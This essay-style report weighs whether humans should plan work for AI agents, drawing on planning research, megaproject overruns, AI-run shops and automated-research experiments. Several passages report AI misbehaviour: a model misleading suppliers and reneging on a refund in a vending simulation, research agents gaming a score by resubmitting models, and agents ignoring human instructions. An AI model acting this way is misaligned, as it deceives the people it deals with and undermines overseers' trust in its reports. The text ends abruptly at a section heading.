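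Rules help less when firms follow them poorly. The SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, already applied to Knight before its loss, and Knight's reviewers had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not asked what would happen if the system sending the orders malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, far less than the $460 million the mistake had already cost.

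A rule requiring human planners would be harder to enforce than a pause. A regulator can easily see whether trading has stopped, but not whether a person has thought about a plan or just approved whatever an AI system suggested. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls. Schulman's quiz would be a better test of whether a person understands a decision, but a firm in a hurry would want easy questions.

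Schulman considers regulation the most serious flaw in his proposal. He expects every profession to lobby for rules that protect its jobs, citing New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union fought to keep them. A requirement for human planners could similarly spread beyond decisions where it prevents harm to ones where it only protects jobs.

A common rule also cannot bind an enemy. The Air Force could make every Patriot unit wait for permission, but that would not slow an incoming Iraqi missile. Firms in one country face a milder version of this problem if their foreign competitors follow different rules. Even a rule that covers everyone does not remove the delay. If every software firm had to use a human planner, none would lose customers by doing so, but the clinics would still wait about twice as long for their system.

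## The record of human planning in chess, projects and company strategy

A planner who answered every handoff immediately could still plan the wrong booking system. Suppose she never thinks of cancellations, and the AI worker completes all 20 of her subgoals without a fault. Patients can then book online but have to phone to cancel, and the receptionists are as busy as before. The quality of human planning may therefore limit what the whole arrangement can achieve, even with a perfect worker.

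### How a plan limits its workers

Let V be the value of the best system the clinics could have. Let q be the share of V that the plan would deliver with perfect work, and e the share of the planned value that the workers actually deliver. The clinics then get

V × q × e

If q is 70%, raising e from 50% to 100% doubles what they get, from 35% to 70% of V. After that, better workers add nothing. Keeping a person as the planner then loses them a tenth of V if an AI planner's q would be 80%, and gains them a tenth if it would be 60%.

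The limit can rise, because a fast worker makes it practical to build a rough version, show it to the receptionists and start again. But this only helps with mistakes that show up quickly. If the clinics should have spent the money on home visits instead, they may not find out for years.

### How many moves ahead people look

Researchers can measure planning precisely in games because they know every rule and every possible move. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game like noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's choices. The model gives each position a rough score, explores the most promising continuations, drops the poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, as people do. Planning depth is the length of the best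 line of play the model finds.

The estimated depth was 4 to 6 moves, counting both players' moves, so people were looking only two or three of their own moves ahead. They planned the later ones more loosely. The estimates may be too high, since they fell when the researchers let the model stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change.

After five sessions of practice, thirty people had gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. A player who gains that much can expect to score about 63% against her old self. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also rose by a little under one move over 100 games.

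Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but did not play measurably better. In the model, this is because they overlooked more features of the board at 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

This is evidence about planning rather than review, but it does not mean that people can manage only six subgoals. The planner of the booking system can write her list down, and no opponent is trying to disrupt it. The finding about attention probably applies better here. If people lose as much by overlooking things as by failing to think ahead, an AI adviser that reminds her of things such as cancellations could raise the limit on what she can plan while she remains in charge.

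### Chess players with computers

Chess has the longest record of people and machines planning together. In June 1998, a year after the computer Deep Blue beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both players could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, though six games are too few to prove it.

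In 2005, the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at choosing which positions their computers should examine and at comparing the answers. The computers suggested most of the moves, so the amateurs' job was somewhere between writing a plan and approving one.

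According to Barak and Edelman, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They add that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the release of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program whose results DeepMind announced in December 2017. They presume that the human players would now be unnecessary.

That is weak evidence of when people stopped adding strength, because organisers may stop holding a tournament when sponsors or spectators lose interest. Draws also hide small differences in strength. In correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games are now drawn, so a person who improved slightly on her program might not win any more games. A better test would pit a person using a program against the same program alone, on the same hardware, over hundreds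 of games. People seem to have still added strength in 2005 and had probably stopped by the late 2010s.

If so, people remained useful for at least eight years after a machine beat the world champion, as one would expect when people and machines have different strengths. It is hard to say whether business planners will have as long. Chess programs could improve by playing millions of games, each with a clear result, but a firm cannot replay its last five years to see whether another strategy would have worked better.

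### Late theses and costly railways

Outside games, the best-documented weakness of human planners is optimism. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name *planning fallacy* to people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. Even their average prediction for how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, 48.6 days, was shorter than the actual average.

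Still, the students' predicted times correlated with their actual times at 0.77. A planner with this bias could therefore tell which of two subgoals would take longer, although she would underestimate the time needed for both.

Buehler and colleagues also recorded what people thought about while predicting. They mostly told themselves a story about how the work would go and ignored how earlier work had gone. When the researchers had people connect their past experience with the prediction, the bias disappeared. So at least some of the planning fallacy can be corrected easily, without an AI planner. *Backward planning*, a later study of another possible remedy, notes that researchers have found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

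People estimating someone else's work made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long it would take. A person planning for AI workers is estimating someone else's work for most of the project, so she may be less optimistic about the worker's two-hour subgoals than about her own 20 handoffs.

Nine out of ten large projects cost more than planned, according to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), an overview by Bent Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades collecting their results. The Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times its estimate. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The railways cost an average of 44.7% more than expected when governments decided to build them, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years.

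Low use of a finished project is a better sign than a cost overrun that the plan had the wrong aim, because perfect construction crews could prevent the overrun but not the low use. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports both problems for 12 urban railways, which cost 40.3% more and carried 47.8% fewer passengers than forecast.

*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) finds that, on average, projects cost 39% more than estimated and their benefits were 10% lower. This contradicts the economist Albert Hirschman, who had hoped that such errors cancel out because planners who underestimate the difficulties also underestimate the benefits.

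The record looks even worse when projects are judged on budget, schedule and benefits together. Flyvbjerg's database now holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. In a summary of their book for Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. But this test counts a project that delivers 99% of its promised benefits as a failure, so the 0.5% figure is a poor measure of how much value was lost.

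There are two further reasons not to treat these numbers as a measure of human planning ability. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters may deliberately understate costs to win approval. An AI planner working for the same promoters might have to do so too. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) also cites critics who want to judge projects over a much longer period than Flyvbjerg does and count more of the people they affect. By that standard, the decision to build the Opera House may have been good even though it was based on a terrible estimate.

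### The argument that better strategists would gain little

Even if people plan badly, an AI planner may not do much better. Barak and Edelman argue that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until predicting the average weather for the time of year works about as well. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another.

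A standard calculation shows why. Suppose a small error in what a forecaster knows today doubles every T days. If her error starts at ε and her forecast becomes useless when it reaches Δ, the forecast is useful for

T × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. If errors double every month, a planner who knows the present twice as accurately sees one month further. One who knows it a thousand times as accurately sees only ten months further. Barak and Edelman do not claim that companies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system, only that they become unpredictable in a similar way.

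They then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI systems run the other entirely. They expect both firms to be about equally good at engineering, since both can use the best AI engineers. The all-AI firm's only advantage is in long-term strategy, where they think extra intelligence matters least.

The human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's example can also take advice from an AI. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to win market share, and she can follow that reasoning and check later whether market share rose. The all-AI firm does better only if the best strategy can't be explained briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through thousands of possible replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a company's board would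 follow one blindly.

This defence of human planning applies only to long-term goals, which Barak and Edelman define as those where nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until after carrying it out. By this definition, designing a bridge or writing software to a specification is a short-term goal, and they expect AI systems to become much better than people at such work. The whole booking system is short-term too. Their argument supports letting a person decide whether the clinics need online booking, but it gives no reason for her to choose the 20 subgoals. A reader of their essay objected to the classification, because good software engineers plan far ahead when they design a program, and mathematicians may follow a research programme for decades before it produces a proof.

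### Do leaders need to be clever?

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use a table of Swedish men's results on the army's entrance tests. A score one standard deviation above average is higher than about 84% of scores.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
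| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

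The table does not support much of this. It shows who gets each job, but not how much better a more intelligent person would do it. Measuring that would require comparing the performance of similar companies whose chief executives have different scores. Medical schools, for example, select students by their grades, which would raise doctors' scores even if the extra intelligence made no difference to patients. Among the chief executives, scores do rise steadily with the size of the company, as one would expect if intelligence mattered more in bigger jobs.

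Moderate test scores are also compatible with exceptional ability. Suppose running a company takes nine unrelated talents in equal measure, such as charm, stamina and judgement of character, and the board finds someone three standard deviations above average overall. On each talent, she will be only about 3/√9, or one, standard deviation above average. If the test measures only one of the nine talents, she will therefore score near one, even though she is one person in a thousand overall.

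Differences among Swedish men also cannot show what a system far outside the human range could do. The table is reasonable evidence that companies do not choose leaders by test scores alone, but it does not settle how valuable superhuman planning would be.

### Growth over the long run

Critics of the chaos argument point out that it works best for systems that stay within bounds, as the weather does. Next July's temperature will be close to that of earlier Julys whatever happens today. But a company's resources, or the technology available to a country, can keep growing for as long as any planner cares about. A planner can then gain by finding choices that increase growth under most circumstances, without having to predict particular events.

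Small improvements of this kind compound. A company that grows 3% a year reaches 2.4 times its original size after 30 years, while one that grows 2% reaches 1.8 times. If an AI planner can add that extra percentage point, its company ends up about a third larger than the other, even though neither company's planner could have predicted any of those years.

Defenders of the chaos argument can answer that people already know the simple rules that produce growth, such as reinvesting profits and keeping good staff. Complicated strategies tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple ones may work better in the long run. This is plausible for a mature business, but less so for one choosing between new technologies, where experts disagree about what the simple rule would be. Neither side has long-run data from companies with AI strategists.

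If AI planned even slightly better than people, firms would face more competitive pressure to hand over control, because a human-led firm would fall a little further behind every year.

### A client who does not know what to ask for

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is pessimistic about human planners for a different reason. He compares people who hope to hand safety research to AI systems with the client in a comic sketch who asks an expert for impossible things, such as seven lines all perpendicular to one another on a flat sheet. A client who does not understand the problem cannot tell a real expert from a confident fraud, asks the wrong questions and misunderstands the answers. Worst of all, he may not notice that the project has failed, so he cannot fix it by trying again. Wentworth therefore thinks the client's understanding is the main limit on such work, and that improving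 the expert does little to raise that limit.

Better tools can help a little. Wentworth mentions aircraft whose pilots kept confusing two identical levers, one for the flaps and one for the landing gear, until engineers put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But someone who understood landing had to design that solution.

However, people often hire experts successfully. Most patients could not design a hip replacement, but they can tell whether they can walk afterwards. Wentworth himself thinks partial understanding helps. His argument is strongest where results are hard to judge, as in safety research, and weaker for a booking system that receptionists can try out within a week.

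Replacing the human planner with an AI would not remove this problem either. Someone still has to tell the AI what the clinics want, and a manager who cannot direct a worker may be no better at directing a planner. An AI planner raises this limit only if it is better than a person at finding out what the client needs.

### Subgoals that people leave unstated

Even a client who knows what she wants may not say it. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study goals that people leave unstated because they assume any plan will meet them. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to cross the river and see the city centre on the way, but doesn't say so because she believes every route includes both. A guide who knows about the metro takes her underground, and she misses both.

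The booking system could fail in the same way. Suppose receptionists ask new patients on the phone whether they need an interpreter. Every booking has always involved a phone call, so nobody lists the question as a requirement, and the online booking form leaves it out.

Tulli and colleagues call a situation a *bottleneck* if every route to the goal passes through it. Their program finds which situations would be bottlenecks under various beliefs the user might hold, since she may want these without saying so. It then looks for a plan that includes all of them and asks her only when it cannot find one. In three of four small simulated worlds with 64 positions, this reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2, but in the fourth it did not reduce the number at all. The preparation took more than five minutes even in worlds this small.

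In a study of 54 people, 68.5% preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question to one that asked about everything, which took 22 questions for the tourist's trip. The study provides evidence about setting goals, not about reviewing results. The method assumes that users always answer correctly, but participants gave the best answer only 68.1% of the time. A human planner who has worked in a clinic might think of the interpreter without asking anyone, so here she could have a higher q than an AI system with better general planning skills.

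### AI systems that run a business

How well AI systems could replace human planners depends on how well they plan over long periods, and a few experiments have tested this by having them run small businesses. In early 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

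A harder version covers a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the best earlier model. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also misled suppliers, and it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Newer models may plan better, but the dollar score does not measure whether they earned the money honestly.

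In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the products and prices, and people restocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and lost money. Later that year, Anthropic used newer models with better tools and added a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop then made money in most weeks. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The AI chief executive, however, approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

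The shop resembled Barak and Edelman's all-AI firm on a tiny scale, but its success did not come from the AI strategist. It also had no human-led rival, so its results don't establish which kind of planner is better. That requires direct comparisons of human and AI plans.

Forecasting contests test one part of planning more cleanly. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems for the probability of future events and scores their answers by squared error. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025, the best AI model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests, scored 0.081. The institute projected that AI systems would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

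If they do, an AI system could estimate how many patients will book online next spring as well as the best human forecasters, and probably better than the booking system's planner. She could use its estimate and still choose the subgoals herself. A contest also supplies the questions, whereas the planner has to realise that cancellations matter before she can ask anyone to forecast them.

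## Experiments that vary who writes or edits the plan

Researchers can find out what a human planner adds by keeping the workers the same and changing who plans for them. Few have done exactly that. In the closest experiments, people edit an AI system's draft, or give the workers a starting idea and then leave. Models have also improved so quickly that a result from one model may not hold for the next.

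### Editing an AI system's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how 248 online participants worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It drafted a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer, in a simulated environment.

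The researchers divided people into four groups of 60 to 64. In two groups, people could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan before the assistant started. In the other two, the assistant followed its own draft. People in one group of each pair also supervised the work by approving each action, asking the assistant to try again or specifying the action themselves. The other group had to accept whatever the assistant did. This design separates the effect of changing a plan from the effect of checking the work.

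He et al. chose three tasks with good draft plans and three with flawed ones. They graded each plan from 1 to 5 and recorded how often the assistant reached the right result.

| Task | Grade of AI plan | AI plan, unsupervised | Edited plan, unsupervised | AI plan, supervised | Edited plan, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
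| TV repair booking | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing lowered the average plan grade from 3.8 to 3.6 in the unsupervised group and to 3.7 in the supervised one. All three good plans got worse. The alarm plan's grade, for example, fell from 5 to 4.3 in the unsupervised group, and the assistant then set the alarms correctly 75% of the time instead of 95%.

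Of the three flawed plans, only the currency plan improved with editing. The draft had put buying euros and selling dollars in one step, so the assistant carried out one transaction and skipped the other. Splitting the step solved the problem, but few people did it. Edits to the other two plans slightly lowered their grades. So even if every draft had been as flawed as these three, the editors would have barely improved them on average.

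People had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to give a correct result, and 81% to 97% trusted each good one. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look reliable.

Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was good but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people step in raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though most still missed the mistake. Across all six tasks, the four groups' average success rates did not differ significantly. Editing had a statistically significant effect on results only for the currency and alarm tasks.

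People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plan. Those who both edited and supervised took longer, so the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned half hour. Their success rate was 56%, compared with 54% for people who did neither.

These participants differed a lot from the planner of the booking system. They had only just learned the plan format, and they earned five pence for each good plan or correct result. The fault in the currency plan was a breach of that format, which an experienced user might have spotted at once. The participants also could not change the plan after the assistant started, whereas she can change hers at every handoff. Each task had only one draft, so the results depend on six plans by an old model. A newer model would probably write fewer bad plans, but people might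 find its remaining mistakes even harder to notice.

### When editing is worth the risk

Suppose a share a of an AI system's plans are flawed. The person editing them repairs a flawed plan with probability f and spoils a good one with probability b. Editing raises the number of good plans only if

a × f > (1 − a) × b

In the unsupervised groups, editing raised success by 10 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by 20 on the alarm task. If we use those as rough values for f and b, editing helps only when more than two thirds of the drafts are flawed. Each figure comes from a single task, so the exact threshold is unreliable. By the same formula, as AI planners improve, editors have to be more reliable for editing to help. When one plan in ten is flawed, editing helps only if an editor is more than nine times as likely to repair a flawed plan as to spoil a good one.

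Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. This is likely because the stronger partner is better at recognising when the other is wrong.

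Combinations of people and AI lost performance on decisions, such as whether a review is fake, and did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images. Writing a plan is arguably closer to creating, and approving one closer to deciding, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation. Most of the AI systems were also much weaker than today's and did not plan anything.

### Tools for planning together

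People may do better developing a plan with an AI system than correcting a finished draft. Cocoa, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a document editor in which a scientist and an AI agent write a research plan together and decide who will do each step. The scientist can change the plan while the work is under way. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant and no harder to use. This is better evidence of how planning together felt to the researchers than of whether it improved their research.

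Magentic-UI, which Microsoft Research released in 2025, lets a person edit an agent's plan before it starts and interrupt it later. Its developers tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and reading files. Working alone, it answered about 30% correctly. With help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it answered about 52% correctly, although it asked for help in only about a tenth of the tasks. The simulated user was another AI model, so the test shows how much a few well-timed facts can help, but not how well people plan.

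People may also find it easier to judge a rough result than a list of steps. One participant in the study by He and colleagues wanted to plan, test the plan and revise it after seeing what happened. Based on interviews with professionals, Petridis and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI system produce a rough draft of the outcome and run through the whole task once as a test. Many of those professionals wanted the system to question their goals before it started.

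### Research ideas carried out by people

A plan can look better than it is until somebody carries it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this with research ideas about language models. They randomly gave each of 43 experienced researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers, who did not know which kind they had, spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the main method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

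In an earlier study, experts had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out, giving the AI ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 overall and the human ideas 4.6. Afterward, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The change was even clearer for effectiveness (how well the proposed method works), where human ideas stayed at 4.8 and AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1.

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure that both reviews used. However, the final difference was not significant when each idea counted once, because there were only 19 human and 24 AI ideas. The experiment therefore shows that the experts overrated the AI ideas on paper, but not that the human ideas were better in the end. People also spent about 19 hours more on each human idea. This may have helped those projects, though reviewers rated the code equally good in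 both groups.

This is a problem when a person only approves plans. A manager who picked from this list by reading it would have favoured the AI ideas and expected more from them than they delivered. The scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. The manager would probably have learned more from a small trial of several ideas than from reading them all carefully.

### Research with an automatic score

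When a computer can score each result, an AI system can run those trials itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running in parallel reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

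Wen and colleagues also varied how much direction people gave the agents. Each agent in one team of nine started with a different research direction, while another team started with none. The first team improved faster and finished with a higher score, while agents in the second soon converged on a few methods. The directions were brief and, according to Anthropic, intentionally ambiguous. One example was a suggestion to try changing how much weight each training example gets. In preliminary experiments, agents often did worse when people planned in more detail and prescribed their workflows.

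The directions seem to have helped because they differed from one another, and an AI system could also have given out nine different suggestions. With only one team in each condition, luck may also have contributed.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger comparison in August 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattering the user. For each one, five agents read a survey of published research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results, for up to 48 hours. Each method's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

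(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method therefore scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on any one of the tests, even if it improved the others.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each one and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

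The comparison favored the agents, which had about 150 scored attempts at each problem, while people had about four. If all attempts had been independent and equally good, the agents would have had about a 97% chance of producing the best one on any given problem and about an 82% chance of winning on all seven. The scoring also penalized people for a single weakness that they had no chance to fix. On three of the problems, no human proposal both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Anthropic treats the result less as a direct comparison than as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

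On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method had the same central idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. They differed mainly in their refinements, so the agents' advantage may have come more from repeated testing than from better ideas.

The more useful experiment for judging human planners compared 30 new runs that each started from one of the human proposals with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to try it faithfully first, but could then improve it or abandon it for something better. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human proposals did not help either. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced people.

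The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. All the agents began by reading human research, so even those without a proposal had many human ideas to use. The person who wrote the proposal chose only the first of many subgoals and never came back, so the experiment doesn't show whether her advice would have helped more after ten hours of results.

People also did an important part of the planning by choosing the problems and the tests. When agents worked to improve their score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A person may therefore contribute more to such a project by choosing several good tests and guarding them against cheating than by suggesting a method.

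Choosing each subgoal would also be slow. If a person spent 15 minutes on the handoff for each of the 150 attempts, she would need 37.5 hours, almost a full working week, for a search that the agents finish in two days.

### Research without a score

Many research questions have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test in which AI agents planned and carried out such work themselves. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on using the model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a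 major conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. People had stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers were impressed by the literature search and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents chose narrow or artificial data and drew conclusions that their results did not support.

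Most of the problems were in planning. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no solution of that kind existed. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

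An initial human plan did not keep the agents from giving up too early. The researchers had told them how long to explore before writing, and the agents acknowledged these rules but later ignored them. With human planners, the worker would have had to stop after each subgoal, and a person could have noticed the problem on the first day.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. This agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It also had the opposite problem with its budget, spending nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days.

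Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

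Nobody tested the same agents with a human planner. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and a person with 15 minutes at each handoff might not have rescued the projects. Since the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, she probably could have helped most after the first disappointing result, when someone had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

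In these cases, experts could at least see that the work was bad. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns of research that looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A human planner would offer little protection, because she would base her next subgoal on a false result.

### Which tasks still gain from human plans

The case for a human planner is weakest when a computer can score each attempt. With Opus 4.6, short human suggestions still helped, at least by adding variety. With Opus 4.8, full proposals from experienced researchers made no measurable difference. The two studies used different problems, so the newer model may not explain the different results. Still, neither study gives a firm much reason to have a person choose every step of such a search.

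Human plans probably still help with open-ended research, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both bad at judging when to persist and when to start again. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from AI planners failing rather than from human planners succeeding. It may also become outdated quickly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

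The results from GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that, for everyday tasks, people without training should not rewrite a plan just because they can. They can contribute more when they have information the AI system lacks, such as which hotel they liked last time.

For the booking system, the worker could plan most of the import itself, because it can use automatic tests to check whether every old appointment reached the new database. In an earlier experiment by some members of the Kirgis team, an agent based on Opus 4.6 built and released a phone app on its own, which suggests that much of the other programming also needs little human planning. But a test will catch the lack of online cancellation only if somebody has first decided that patients should be able to cancel online. The planner would do better to spend an hour with the receptionists than to rearrange a sensible list of 20 subgoals.

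None of these experiments measured a human planner's value directly. That would require running the same model on the same project twice, once with a person choosing each subgoal and once with the model choosing them, with people reviewing the work equally often in both runs.

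## Randomised trials of AI coding assistants

A developer with an AI coding assistant works much like the planner of the booking system. She decides what to do next, gives the assistant a short step and checks the result. Several randomised trials have compared developers who have this help with developers who have no AI, not with an AI system that plans for itself. They can show how much time the arrangement saves on a single task, but not how much time it loses by keeping a person as the planner. They also measure planning and reviewing together, because the same person does both.

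### The early trials

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code, finished 55.8% faster. Three of the four researchers worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a later trial at Google, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

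Both trials used tasks that researchers had made up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a simple web server is unlike most programming work, and that the model behind Copilot had probably seen many similar servers in training.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied ordinary work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers. Across all 4,867 developers, those using it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and that less experienced developers used the tool more and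 gained more from it.

The registry entry for these experiments, Peng (2024), *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, dates them from September 2022 to May 2023 and lists the number of pull requests among the main outcomes. This measure is convenient, but a developer who splits one pull request into two appears to have done twice as much work.

The AI's steps in these early trials were far smaller than the booking system's two-hour subgoals. Copilot suggested a line or a function, and the developer had to fit it into the code, run it and test it. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) distinguish such tools from agents, which edit files, run tests and correct their own errors. They say agents reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025.

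### METR's 2025 trial

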